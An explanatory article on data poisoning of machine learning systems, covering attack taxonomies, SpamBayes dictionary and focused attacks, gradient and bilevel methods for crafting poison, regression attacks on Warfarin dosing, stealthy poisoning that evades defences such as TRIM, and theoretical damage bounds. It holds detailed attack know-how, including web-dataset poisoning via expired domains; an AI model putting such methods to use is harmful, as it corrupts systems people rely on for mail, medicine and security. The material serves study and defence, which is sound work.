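# Poisoned training data in systems that drive decisions: accuracy and utility as measures of harm

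## Training-time attacks and the systems they target

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine learning system learns from. The attacker supplies examples without breaking into the system or changing its code. The system trains on them as usual, and the damage appears later in its output. The earliest such attacks, from around 2006, targeted spam filters, malware detectors and intrusion detectors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) lists deep networks and large language models among the targets researchers have studied since.

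Most of this research measures an attack by the number of wrong predictions it causes. But predictions are usually used to make decisions. A mail program uses them to decide whether to move a message to the junk folder, and a wildlife park uses them to decide which valley to send its rangers to. The harm an attack does depends on the results of those decisions, and the number of wrong predictions may not track that harm.

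### A spam filter and its training data

The spam filter is the field's stock example. Suppose a mail program holds a few thousand old messages, each with a label: spam, or legitimate mail (which the literature calls "ham"). These labelled messages are the training set. The learner is the procedure that turns them into a classifier, a function $f$ that takes a new message $x$ and returns a label. Many classifiers are possible, so the learner needs a way to score mistakes. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ does this: it is zero when the prediction matches the true label $y$ and positive when it does not. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the learner's task as

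$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

In words: out of a family $F$ of candidate classifiers, pick the one with the smallest total loss on the training set $S$.

SpamBayes is the spam filter that researchers in this area have attacked most thoroughly. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), it scores each token (roughly, each word) by how often the token appeared in spam and in ham. It then combines the scores of all the tokens in a message into a single number and compares that number with two thresholds to label the message spam, ham or unsure.

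A classifier's makers test it on a set of labelled messages that were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of these messages that it labels correctly, so a filter that gets 980 out of 1,000 right has an accuracy of 98%. Common messages dominate this average. As Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in *SoK*, a classifier can therefore be badly wrong on rare inputs and still score very well. An attacker can deliberately search for those rare inputs.

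The test score also assumes that future mail will resemble past mail, a property statisticians call stationarity. Spam changes all the time, so people keep retraining their filters on incoming mail, some of which attackers send. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that a learner which updates continuously gives an adversary the chance to shape each update, and that a gradual attack may be hard to spot. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless.

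Systems that train on the open web are vulnerable in a similar way, on a larger scale. *SAGE* (2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues on LAION-400M and COYO-700M, two very large datasets that index material held on other people's websites. Some of those websites' domain names had expired, and an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of such a dataset by buying them.

### Three distinctions between attacks

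In 2006 Barreno and colleagues proposed a classification of attacks on learning systems that most later work has kept. It has three independent axes, called influence, security violation and specificity. Each axis has two ends, so there are eight classes of attack. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) developed the classification further in *The security of machine learning*, using spam examples.

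Influence concerns whether the attacker can affect training, as they can in a causative attack (poisoning). Suppose a spammer plans a campaign with the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages consist of the same words, so a filter that evaluates words one at a time cannot tell them apart. Once the filter has trained on the harmless message as legitimate mail, the pitch has a good chance of getting through. The filter must retrain before the campaign starts, however, and some words (the example in the 2010 paper is "Viagra") may be so strongly tied to spam that a few innocent uses will not change how the filter treats them.

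In an exploratory attack (evasion), the spammer changes the spam rather than the filter, for instance by replacing telltale words with less common synonyms. This also has a drawback for the spammer, since a garbled advertisement probably sells less.

Security violation refers to the kind of error the attacker wants to cause. Both spammers above commit integrity attacks, in which something harmful gets past the filter as a false negative. In an availability attack, the attacker wants to make the filter useless to the people who rely on it. They might send spam full of everyday words, so that the filter, once retrained, treats those words as evidence of spam and sends ordinary mail to the junk folder. An attacker can also mount an exploratory availability attack by putting the victim's address in the "From" line of a spam campaign, so that bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's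 inbox.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons an attacker might want a spam filter to block a victim's legitimate mail. A user who keeps losing real messages is likely to switch the filter off, and will then see all the spam. Or the attacker may own a business and want to stop a competitor from receiving orders by email. In both cases, the attacker profits from what the user does, or fails to do, as a result of the misclassification.

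The definition of an "availability" violation varies slightly between papers. The 2006 and 2011 papers define it as causing so many errors, of both kinds, that the system becomes effectively unusable, while the 2010 paper ties it mainly to false positives, which are legitimate items the filter blocks. Whether a system is "unusable" is hard to judge from accuracy alone, because it depends on how many lost messages a user will tolerate. Huang and colleagues also added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses the system's responses to extract confidential information about its data or users.

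Specificity describes how many inputs the attacker wants to affect, and it ranges from one input to all of them. The experiments on SpamBayes included an attack near each end of this range. The indiscriminate one, a dictionary attack, uses emails that contain a very long list of words, perhaps the whole vocabulary of the victim's language. After training on them, the filter assigns a higher spam score to every word on the list, which makes it more likely to mark legitimate mail of all kinds as spam. The targeted one, a focused attack, is aimed at a single legitimate email that the attacker knows something about. The attacker guesses some of the words it will contain and puts them in the attack emails, so that the filter blocks the legitimate email when it arrives.

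### Describing an attacker

A security test needs a fuller description of the attacker than the eight classes give. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey covering both poisoning and evasion, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability.

The attacker's goal includes the kind of violation and the specificity, as described above. When there are more than two classes, it also includes whether the attacker wants any wrong answer or a particular one, such as a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign.

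An attacker's knowledge can cover the training data, the features the system uses, the learning algorithm, and the parameters that training produced. An attacker who knows all four is unrealistic, but testing against one gives an upper bound on the damage. More often, the attacker knows the features and the type of algorithm but has neither the data nor the parameters. They can then collect similar data, train a stand-in model, develop an attack against it and try that attack on the real system, where it frequently works too. Some papers claim attacks that require no knowledge of the system and use only its answers to queries. Biggio and Roli reasonably doubt that description, since anyone who attacks a classifier of animal pictures knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals.

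An attacker's capability is what they can change and how much. Poisoners can alter training data, which evaders cannot do. Attackers also face practical constraints. A malware author, for example, can add code that never runs but cannot delete the code that does the damage. For poisoning, the main limit is the attack budget, such as the share of training points that the attacker controls. Sometimes attackers need only ordinary user accounts. In 2016 Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, after 16 hours because it had started posting racist remarks. Biggio and Roli count this as a real case of poisoning.

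With these pieces in place an attack becomes an optimization problem. Write $\theta$ for what the attacker knows, $\Phi(D_c)$ for the set of changes they can make to their samples $D_c$, and $A$ for a function that scores how well the attack serves their goal. The best attack is then

$$D_c^* \in \arg\max_{D_c' \in \Phi(D_c)} A(D_c', \theta)$$

In this formula, $A$ can measure money as well as errors. Biggio and Roli choose prediction error when they turn to poisoning. They define it as an attempt to increase the number of misclassified samples, and for the general case they take $A$ to be the classifier's loss on clean data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, still sorts attackers the same way, and classifies the poisoning of today's large models by the attacker's goals and knowledge, among other criteria.

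### Two works on finished models

Papers on poisoning often cite two other works that are not about poisoning. They are relevant here because they measure success in quite different ways.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, study a spammer who faces a finished filter and can send it test messages. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. They also have an ideal message $x^a$, the one that would sell best, and every departure from it costs something:

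$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i \, |x_i - x_i^a|$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ (for instance, whether a word is present) and $a_i$ is the penalty for changing it. Removing the product's name would presumably carry a large penalty, and removing a filler word a small one. The task is to find the lowest-penalty message that the filter lets through, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

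For a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each feature and compares the total with a threshold, the method is simple when the features are continuous. The spammer changes the blocked message into the accepted one, a feature at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must carry some weight, so the spammer uses it as a yardstick and measures the weights of the other features by pushing each one up or down until the label flips again. Then they go back to the ideal message and change only the feature that moves the total most per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek prove that this can come as close as the spammer likes to the minimum cost. With yes-or-no features the problem is harder, and even deciding whether a given word matters to the filter is NP-complete (no known efficient method solves every case). But if all changes cost the same, a spammer can still find a message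 that costs at most twice the minimum. The spammer doesn't need a full picture of the filter, and the number of errors it makes on other people's mail is irrelevant to the attack.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, take the side of the defender. Other researchers had shown that tiny changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network misclassify it. Their answer is to train the network against the worst such change:

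$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted changes. The inner maximization represents the attacker, who looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ the most. The researchers approximate it by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that increases the loss and then pulling the image back inside the permitted range. The outer minimization adjusts the network to do well on the altered images. The defender makes these alterations to the training data, and the attacker changes only the inputs to the finished network, so this is not a defence against poisoning. Mądry and colleagues reported that, under the strongest attacks they tried, accuracy was above 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a set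 of small colour images.

### From predictions to payoffs

A prediction is usually a middle step in a longer process. Papernot and colleagues describe a process in which sensors or databases supply inputs, a model turns these into an output, and a system or person acts on the output. For example, a car brakes when it detects a stop sign, and a network that detects an intrusion blocks traffic from the source address. When training is included, the process runs from data to model to decision to payoff, and an opponent often sees the decision and reacts to it.

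Utility is the usual numerical measure of payoff, or how good an outcome is for a given party. The same outcome can have a high utility for a spammer and a low one for the owner of the inbox. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Decision loss, which many papers call regret, is the utility that someone loses by acting on a prediction instead of on the truth.

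Opponents who react call for some game theory. In a Stackelberg game one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. Security games apply this to protection. A defender has too few guards for all the targets and assigns each target a probability of protection, and an attacker who knows these probabilities picks a target. Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, give the expected utilities of an attack on target $i$ when the defender protects it with probability $x_i$:

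$$U^d_i = x_i R^d_i + (1 - x_i) P^d_i \qquad U^a_i = x_i P^a_i + (1 - x_i) R^a_i$$

$R$ is a reward and $P$ a penalty, for the defender ($d$) or the attacker ($a$). The defender gets their reward if the target is protected, and the attacker gets theirs if it is not.

In an invented example, a park has one patrol to watch two places, a waterhole and a ridge. A poacher gains 5 at the waterhole or 1 at the ridge if the place is unguarded, and loses 1 at either if the patrol is there. The park loses whatever the poacher gains, and loses nothing if the patrol is where the poacher goes. If the patrol spends 75% of its days at the waterhole and the rest at the ridge, the poacher can expect to gain 0.5 at either place. With slightly more time at the waterhole, the ridge becomes the poacher's better choice, and the park's expected utility is about −0.75, the best it can achieve.

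Now suppose the rangers wrongly conclude from last year's snares that the ridge is also worth 5 to the poacher. The two places look identical to them, so their best plan under that belief is to split the patrol evenly. The poacher can then expect 2 at the waterhole and 0 on the ridge, so he chooses the waterhole. The park's expected utility drops to −2.5, a decision loss of about 1.75. A poacher who understood this might well set a few snares on the ridge to mislead the rangers, which would in effect be data poisoning.

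### Accuracy or utility

Standard security games have a learning stage like the rangers'. The defender fits a model of attackers' behaviour to records of past attacks, then computes the protection that does best against that model. Butler and colleagues consider a defender who suspects that a clever attacker has planted some of the records. They call this deception analogous to a causative attack, citing Huang and colleagues for the term. But they say that they aim to maximize the defender's utility, whereas "in adversarial learning, the end goal is prediction accuracy". The works they list under adversarial learning include those by Lowd and Meek and by Mądry and colleagues.

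To a reader of these works, this description of the field seems about half right.

Huang and colleagues describe a game in which the attacker tries to cause poor predictions, which are compared at the end with the true labels. The SpamBayes experiments plot the percentage of legitimate mail that the filter misclassifies. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) still defines indiscriminate poisoning as an attempt to lower overall test accuracy.

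Other works fit this description poorly because they define attacks in terms of cost or utility. Lowd and Meek judge an attack by its cost to the adversary. In the 2010 version of the game, Barreno and colleagues assign the attacker and defender each a cost for every combination of message, true label and predicted label, and score the outcome by total cost, which is negative utility. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik writes the poisoner's aim as a general utility function of the trained model, minus the cost of tampering with the data. He calls maximizing error "a proxy", though one that has served the field well. The field has therefore long included utility in its notation, even where the experiments report error rates.

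Utility is difficult to use as a measure of harm because it requires knowing the payoffs. Biggio and Roli warn that real attackers' objectives may not match those assumed in game models, and a defender who optimizes against the wrong payoffs could end up worse off than one who only tried to predict accurately.

Butler and colleagues make their remark in a review of related work and do not argue for it there. The stronger version to be tested is that, when predictions are used to make a decision, the harm from a poisoning attack should be measured by the utility the decision maker loses, and that prediction accuracy can be a misleading measure of that harm.

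## How an attacker chooses the data to corrupt

An attacker who plants training data has only indirect control over the model. They choose some examples, the learner fits a model to those examples along with everyone else's, and the damage depends on the model that comes out. To pick good examples, the attacker has to predict how the learner will respond to them. Researchers write this as a bilevel problem, meaning an optimization problem with another one inside it:

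$$\max_{D_p \in \Phi} \; A(D_{val}, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w} \; L(D_{tr} \cup D_p, \, w)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training. The learner trains on the clean data $D_{tr}$ and the poisoned data $D_p$ combined, and $w^*$ is the value of the model's parameters $w$ that minimizes the training loss $L$. The attacker solves the outer problem, on the left. As before, $A$ is the attacker's objective and $\Phi$ is the set of options open to them, here every poisoned set that fits the attack budget and the permitted range of values. The attacker computes $A$ on $D_{val}$, a set of clean examples.

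This notation is close to that of *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018). *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) treats the problem as a Stackelberg game. The attacker leads by planting data and the learner follows by training on it, whereas in a security game the defender leads.

### One bad point among ten

Suppose a learner estimates the average reading of a sensor from nine readings, all of them 0. Taking a mean is a simple form of training, because the mean is the value with the smallest total squared distance to the data. Now an attacker adds a tenth reading, $v$. The new estimate is

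$$w^* = \frac{9 \cdot 0 + v}{10} = \frac{v}{10}$$

so a reading of 10 moves the estimate from 0 to 1. If the attacker's objective is the average squared error on the nine clean readings, that also goes from 0 to 1.

There is no reason to stop at 10. A reading of 1,000 would move the estimate to 100, and with no limit on $v$ a single point can push the mean as far as the attacker likes. But if the system rejects any reading outside the range from 0 to 1, one planted point can shift the estimate by at most 0.1. The attacker then needs more points. With $k$ readings at a limit of $M$, the estimate becomes $kM/(9+k)$, so when $M$ is 1 it takes nine planted readings, as many as there are real ones, to reach 0.5. (The next section deals with general limits of this kind.)

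When the learner fits a line, the position of the planted point matters as well as its size. Take nine clean points at height 0, three each at $x = -1$, $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The best line through them is flat. The attacker may add one point, with $x$ between −1 and 1 and a height $y$ of at most 10. If they put it at $x = 0$ and height 10, the line rises by 1 and stays flat. In general, a point at $(x, y)$ gives the line a slope of

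$$\frac{3xy}{20 + 3x^2}$$

which is about 1.3 for a point at $x = 1$ and height 10. The average squared error on the clean points is 1 with the planted point in the middle and about 1.9 with it at the edge. Jagielski and colleagues found much the same on real data, where the most effective poisoned points were near the corners of the permitted range.

### Following the gradient

An attacker with two numbers to choose could simply try many combinations. A small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so trying combinations is hopeless, and most attacks instead start from some plausible point and improve it a little at a time. For this the attacker needs the gradient of $A$, which gives the direction in which to move the point so that the objective rises fastest. The chain rule splits it in two. For the sensor,

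$$\frac{dA}{dv} = \frac{dw^*}{dv} \cdot \frac{dA}{dw^*}$$

The second factor is easy to compute, since it is just the rate at which the attacker's score changes as the model changes. The first is harder because $w^*$ is the result of a whole training run.

One way to get it uses the learner's optimality conditions. At the bottom of the loss the slope is zero, which for the sensor means $10w^* - v = 0$. This must still be true after the attacker changes $v$ slightly and the learner refits. Differentiating both sides by $v$ therefore gives $10 \, (dw^*/dv) - 1 = 0$, so $dw^*/dv$ is 1/10, and the attacker has found the effect of retraining without retraining. With many parameters and a planted point $x_p$, the same argument gives

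$$\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_p} = -\left(\nabla_w^2 L\right)^{-1} \, \nabla_{x_p} \nabla_w L$$

The matrix $\nabla_w^2 L$ measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values, and $\nabla_{x_p} \nabla_w L$ measures how much a small move of the planted point changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. For the sensor, these are 10 and −1, respectively.

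The other way is to differentiate through the training steps. Suppose the learner starts at 0 and at each step moves halfway towards the mean of its data. Its estimate is $0.05v$ after one step, $0.075v$ after two and $0.0875v$ after three, approaching $0.1v$. An attacker can follow a few of these steps, differentiate the resulting estimate and accept a derivative that is slightly too small. This method suits neural networks, which have too many parameters for the matrix above to be practical and whose training may not end at an exact minimum.

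*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes an attack that uses gradients to choose a poisoned training point. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, and only some of the training points, the support vectors, determine that boundary. The attack copies a real example from one class and relabels it as the other. It then uses the gradient of the loss on a validation set to move the point a small step in the direction that raises the loss, refits the machine, and repeats until the loss stops rising. The steps must be small because the gradient formula holds only while the same points remain support vectors. For a linear boundary, the attack must also limit how far the point can move, since the loss could otherwise grow indefinitely.

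They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0). Each machine trained on 100 images. In the runs they illustrate, one planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. In the first pair, the image began as a 7 labelled as a 1, and its lower stroke straightened during the attack until it looked more like a 1. Before these changes, the mislabelled image did much less harm.

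This is a striking result for a single image, but the training set was very small and the attacker could see all of it. The results also varied a good deal from run to run when Biggio and colleagues repeated the attack with more points.

A gradient attack may stop at a local maximum, so experiments with one may understate the damage that the best attack could do. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, try to put an upper limit on that damage. Logistic regression predicts the probability that an example belongs to a class, and their version has a single best fit. They can therefore replace the inner problem, fitting the model to the poisoned data, with the condition that the slope of the loss is zero, and solve the resulting problem with a general-purpose solver. On eight datasets, their reformulation gave much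 tighter upper limits within a fixed time, but certifying that an attack was the best possible remained difficult.

### SpamBayes: an attack without gradients

For some learners the attacker can solve the outer problem by reasoning alone. Nelson and colleagues did this for the spam filter SpamBayes. They took the attacker's objective to be the expected spam score of the victim's next legitimate email:

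$$\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p} \left[ I_a(m) \right]$$

Here $a$ is the attack email, $m$ is the next legitimate email, $p$ describes what the attacker knows about the words in $m$, and $I_a(m)$ is the score $m$ receives after the filter has trained on $a$. Adding a word to the attack email does not change the score of any other word, and a message's score never falls when the score of one of its words rises. Extra words therefore never hurt the attacker, so the best attack email contains every possible word. The dictionary attack approximates this in practice. If the attacker knows exactly which email they want to block, they need to include only the words in that email, as in the focused attack.

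The filter's formula shows why a few messages have such a large effect. Before some smoothing, the score of a word $t$ is

$$P_S(t) = \frac{N_H \, N_S(t)}{N_H \, N_S(t) + N_S \, N_H(t)}$$

where $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and $N_S(t)$ and $N_H(t)$ are the numbers that contain the word. Say that "invoice" appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate emails and 5 of 5,000 spam emails. Its score is about 0.09, close to the innocent end of the scale. After 101 attack emails that all contain "invoice", the score is about 0.68. Most words are rare, so a hundred extra appearances can outweigh everything the filter had learned about them.

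Nelson and colleagues ran the experiment on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on mail from the company Enron. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. That attack used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups. It worked better than an attack using an English dictionary of 98,568 words because real emails contain slang and spelling mistakes. For the focused attack, the researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack emails to a set of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter still changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

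The 1% figure understates the size of the dictionary attack. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that attack emails making up 2% of the messages contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. Someone who counted words instead of messages would surely notice. The researchers also tried a defence that retrains the filter with and without each new email and rejects emails that do too much harm. In a small test, it caught every dictionary attack email and flagged no ordinary spam. It could not identify the focused attack emails, because the message they were meant to block had not arrived yet.

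### Regression

In regression the model predicts a number, so the attacker can choose a planted point's outcome as well as its features. Jagielski and colleagues were the first to do this. They attacked linear models that predict house prices, loan interest rates, and doses of the blood thinner Warfarin. For each model they used 1,400 records, scaled all values to between 0 and 1, and let the attacker control between 4% and 20% of the training set.

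In the worst case, the poisoned model's average squared error was 155.7 times that of the clean model. The size of the effect varied widely with the data. For one type of linear model at 20% poisoning, an older attack adapted from classification produced an error of 0.054 on house prices, while the best new attack produced 0.369. On loans, the errors were 0.027 and 0.038. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that this is because the loan data did not fit a straight line well even before poisoning, so planted points stood out less and could not shift the line as much.

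They also converted the errors on the Warfarin data into doses. With 20% poisoning, the median change in a patient's predicted dose was 139%, and for a tenth of patients the dose changed by about 359% or more. At 8% poisoning, the predicted dose still changed by around 75% for half of the patients. These changes in dose are a better indication of possible harm than squared error, but they don't measure what would happen to the patients.

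The same researchers proposed a defence called TRIM. It fits a line, keeps the points closest to it, refits the line to those points and repeats until nothing changes. Against their own attacks, TRIM brought the error to within 1% of the clean model's.

### Neural networks

Neural networks have proved harder to poison indiscriminately. Mislabelled examples barely affect them, and when Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled digits as clean ones, the accuracy of two networks fell by 0.1 points or less. Some gradient attacks had looked effective, but only on small subsets of the data. When Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set and kept the poisoned share at 3%, two of the older attacks became weaker. One of these, which differentiates through training steps, ran for 239 hours on the full set of digits and lowered a network's accuracy by 0.37 points.

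Their own attack trains a second network to produce the poison, which takes clean images with their labels and returns altered images with the same labels, thousands at a time. In each round, the attacking network takes one step, using an efficient approximation to the gradient formula above, and the victim network then takes 20 ordinary training steps. Afterwards, the researchers train a new victim network on the clean and poisoned images together and measure its accuracy. The table gives their results with poison equal to 3% of the training set. CIFAR-10 is the set of small colour images.

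| Data | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 92.35% | 89.56% |
| MNIST | Three-layer network | 98.04% | 96.54% |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 99.13% | 98.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 69.44% | 65.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, a deeper network | 94.95% | 89.41% |

These drops look modest next to the results for support vector machines, but ResNet-18 still made roughly twice as many mistakes, up from about 5 in 100 images to more than 10. Lu and colleagues had hoped for drops much larger than the poisoned share of the data. They list the smaller drops as a limitation, along with the computation needed to attack bigger models and datasets. The attack on ResNet-18 took 162 hours, split across eight processors.

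The bilevel approach generally requires a lot of computation. According to *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025), this has made attacks based on rules of thumb more appealing. Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation needed for the gradients, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses the set-up from Lu and colleagues as one of its test problems. The effect was larger in *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), where adding 200 samples could leave a network's accuracy on MNIST 10% lower after five passes through the data. However, five passes is a short training run, and under a related attack some of the networks had nearly recovered by the end of it.

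### Attacks that try not to be noticed

The regression attacks of 2018 put their points in the corners of the permitted range, where a defence like TRIM can find them. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that a real attacker would avoid this, because a victim who notices the poison may throw the whole training set away. They add a second term to the attacker's objective:

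$$\alpha \, L(D_{val}, w^*) - (1 - \alpha) \, R$$

$L(D_{val}, w^*)$ is the model's error on clean data, as before, and $R$ is the risk of detection. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the attacker cares only about damage. $R$ is calculated by shifting the line fitted to clean data up and down by one standard deviation of its errors, then multiplying together the poisoned points' losses from the two shifted lines. $R$ is small for points about as far from the clean line as ordinary data tend to be. These points pull the model in the wrong direction without looking unusual.

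Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use, with linear models and neural networks. They compared three defences, including TRIM, with no defence. When $\alpha$ was 0.1, so that stealth mattered most, most defences made linear models perform worse than they did with no defence. The defences removed real data that lay far from the line and kept poisoned data that lay close to it. Some also failed against the undisguised attack once the attacker controlled more than about 15% of the data.

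Stealthier attacks, with a lower $\alpha$, caused less error in an undefended model because each planted point could do less, so the attacker had to plant more of them. The sensor attacker who can use only values up to 1 is in the same position. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider large shares of poison realistic because many industrial sensors come from the same few suppliers and have the same weaknesses. An attacker who can compromise one can therefore easily compromise many. That seems plausible for a factory but less so for, say, a hospital's patient records. They also assume that the attacker knows the training data and the model, but not the defence.

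They propose their own defence, BayesClean, which fits a regression that estimates its own uncertainty and rejects points outside a band around the prediction. Poison that is inconsistent with the clean data widens the band, so the defence discards fewer clean points as the share of poison grows. Unlike TRIM, it can be used without knowing in advance how many points are poisoned. It did better than most alternatives when poison made up more than 20–30% of the data, and about as well against small, undisguised attacks.

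### The attacker's objective is a choice

In all of these experiments, the attacker tries to make predictions worse. Biggio, Costa, Lu, Jagielski and their colleagues maximize a loss on clean data. Nelson and colleagues maximize the spam score of legitimate mail, which stands in for misclassification, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues combine error with the risk of detection. Error is a convenient objective because the attacker can compute it from clean examples without knowing how the predictions will be used.

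The same method works whether the attacker measures harm by accuracy or by utility. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, study an attacker who alters examples one by one as they reach a learner that updates continuously. At each step, the attacker's objective adds a penalty for the size of the alteration to a penalty that is low when the model has the properties the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues leave those properties open. The attacker might want the model to be close to a particular target model, far from a good one, or to behave in a certain way on a few special examples. The attacker could also aim to increase the loss of a person who acts on the predictions. This would change only the factor in the chain rule that relates the attacker's score to the model, not the effect of the planted data on the model.

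When Jagielski and colleagues attacked the warfarin model, they chose poisoned data to maximize squared error and worked out the changes in dose afterwards. Squared error treats a dose that is too high as exactly as bad as one that is too low by the same amount. An attacker who wanted patients to bleed would count only the doses that were too high, and would probably choose different data as a result.

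## How much damage a given share of bad data can do

An experiment with one attack shows how much damage that attack did, but a cleverer attacker might have done more. A defender who relies on partly untrustworthy data would rather have a limit on the damage from any attack of a given size.

### A limit for all learners

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), proved that no learner can guarantee high accuracy once enough of its examples are bad. In their model, each example has the same probability $\eta$ of being bad. An adversary with unlimited computing power, who knows the truth and the learner's internal state, replaces each bad example with anything they like. The learner must still produce, with high probability, a classifier whose error on clean data is below $\varepsilon$. It has to manage this whatever the truth is and however common each kind of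 input is. For all but trivial learning problems, this is impossible when

$$\eta \geq \frac{\varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon}$$

For 90% accuracy, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the limit is 1/11, or about 9%.

The proof uses two possible truths that produce identical data. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a simpler version with only two kinds of input. Suppose 90% of a person's mail comes from colleagues and is plainly legitimate, and the other 10% is newsletters. Some people want newsletters and others consider them spam, so the filter has to learn which kind of person this is. A set of 1,000 honest examples contains about 900 emails from colleagues and 100 newsletters, all correctly labeled. The adversary adds 100 newsletters with the wrong label, which make up 1/11 of the new total.

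The filter now has 100 newsletters marked as spam and 100 marked as legitimate, and it would have the same data if the user's tastes were reversed. Whichever label it gives newsletters, it gets 10% of the mail wrong for one of the two kinds of user. More data would not help, because all the counts would grow in proportion. The argument also works if the 10% are invoices, although losing those would harm the user far more.

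Random mistakes do much less harm. Suppose a careless clerk flips each label with probability $\eta$. Diochnos shows that a classifier with a true error of $R$ will then disagree with a share $\eta + (1 - 2\eta)R$ of the labels. If $\eta$ is 30%, a perfect classifier disagrees with 30% of them and a classifier with a true error of 10% disagrees with 34%. The better classifier still disagrees with fewer labels, so with enough data the learner can find it, as long as $\eta$ is below one half. The same is true if an adversary decides whether to flip the labels but can only touch examples picked at random. In the mail example, nine out of ten of those examples would be emails from colleagues. The adversary in Kearns and Li's model is so effective because they can put every bad example where it does the most harm.

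Some poisoners can also choose which real examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, call this "nasty" noise. Such an attacker could relabel 50 of the 100 real newsletters, which would leave the filter with an even split of labels on newsletters while corrupting only 5% of the data.

In principle, learners can come close to this limit. Kearns and Li show that for many learning problems, a learner that searches through every candidate classifier can reach an error below $\varepsilon$ if the share of bad examples, $\eta$, is less than $\varepsilon/4$, though the search may take impossibly long. The learner also needs more data as $\eta$ approaches the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, it needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2$ examples when $\eta$ is $\Delta$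 below the limit.

This result implies that when 1% of the examples are bad, no learner can guarantee an error below about 1%. Ordinary learners can do far worse. Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail by adding attack emails that made up about 1% of its training set.

### The worst case for a particular dataset

Kearns and Li's limit is for the least favourable problem anyone could construct. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) instead estimates the worst case for a given dataset and defence. It describes poisoning as a game in which the defender has $n$ clean examples and the attacker, who can see them and knows the defender's algorithm, adds $pn$ more. The attacker can't alter existing examples, because that would mean breaking into the system. The defender trains on the combined data, and the score is the model's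 average loss on new, clean data.

The defender filters the data before training. Steinhardt and colleagues study two filters, both based on the centroid of each class, which is the average position of its examples. The sphere filter discards points that are too far from the centroid of their class. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centroids. Call the set of points that pass both filters $F$. For any model $\theta$, the following quantity is then an approximate upper limit on the damage:

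$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + p \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

The first term is the average loss on the clean examples, and the second is the loss at the worst point that passes the filters, multiplied by the share of poison. Their sum is an upper bound on the training loss because the defender trains after the attacker has planted the poison. Training minimizes the total loss, so the total can't be higher than it would be for any fixed $\theta$. Against a fixed $\theta$, the attacker raises the loss most by putting all the planted points at that worst point.

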